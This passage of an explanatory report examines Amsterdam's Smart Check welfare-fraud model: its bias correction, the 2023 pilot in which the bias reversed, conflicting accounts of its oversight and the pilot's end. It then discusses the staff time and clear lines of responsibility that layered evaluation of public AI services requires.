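The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, improving one measure tends to make another worse. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

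It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, cases that deserved investigation counted for less and cases that didn't counted for more. The reverse applied to Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Lighthouse Reports also found bias against parents, which the city hadn't checked for.

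The training data help to explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. If a model catches 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 25% of the rest, 76% of its flags are correct when half of all applications are faulty, but only 19% are correct when 7% are faulty. Lighthouse Reports considers the extra flags easy to fix by raising the threshold for a flag, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

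Accounts of the Smart Check pilot conflict on whether people also screened applications, which affects how to interpret the pilot. Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with that of caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, staff check the model's labels afterwards. That would catch some wrong flags, but it isn't an independent comparison.

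The register entry also shows why public records need checking. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and lists the algorithm as out of use, but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and selecting cases better than staff. The pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Stopping was easier to justify than continuing, since the team could no longer confidently say the model didn't discriminate.

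The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, had objected much earlier. In March 2022 it told the city to end the experiment, calling the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age, but the council had no power to stop the project.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased too. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, therefore called the decision "a bit like no decision". A city that evaluates only the new system can reject it without learning whether the old one is any better.

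### Staff time and responsibility

Evaluating a service in several layers takes time, though sampling reduces the work. For the permit assistant, checking 100 applications at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours a month, and 50 half-hour phone calls take another 25. With two days for the outside reviewer, the total is about 66 hours, or a little over three minutes for each of the 1,200 people who opened the chat. In a service with 60 users a month, the reviewer's two days alone would amount to 16 minutes per person, so a full review might be needed only once a year. Manheim similarly recommends matching the effort to the importance of the measure and the likelihood that someone will manipulate it.

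Sampling also makes San Diego's single post look more workable. The city had 155 KPIs in its 2026 budget. A full-time employee working 1,700 hours a year would have 11 hours for each KPI, but could spend 85 hours on each of 20 chosen at random. Departments wouldn't know in advance which KPIs would be checked, so they would have a reason to keep all of them accurate.

Blurred responsibility is harder to deal with. When five groups check a service, each can assume that another will find the problem. Lyu and colleagues report a "liability mismatch" in services for children with special educational needs, where the people formally responsible for overseeing AI often lacked the authority or ability to act. In Amsterdam, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check before the pilot, but none of their approvals established whether it would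 work on live applications.

A city can reduce the confusion by naming one person responsible for each layer and one who can stop the system, and by deciding in advance which results would require stopping it. The permit assistant, for example, might lose the power to turn people away if fewer than 70% of entitled users in any district get their permit. Amsterdam had decided to judge its Smart Check pilot on whether the system was free of bias and whether it worked better than caseworkers. It failed on both, which gave Groot Wassink a clear basis for ending the pilot.
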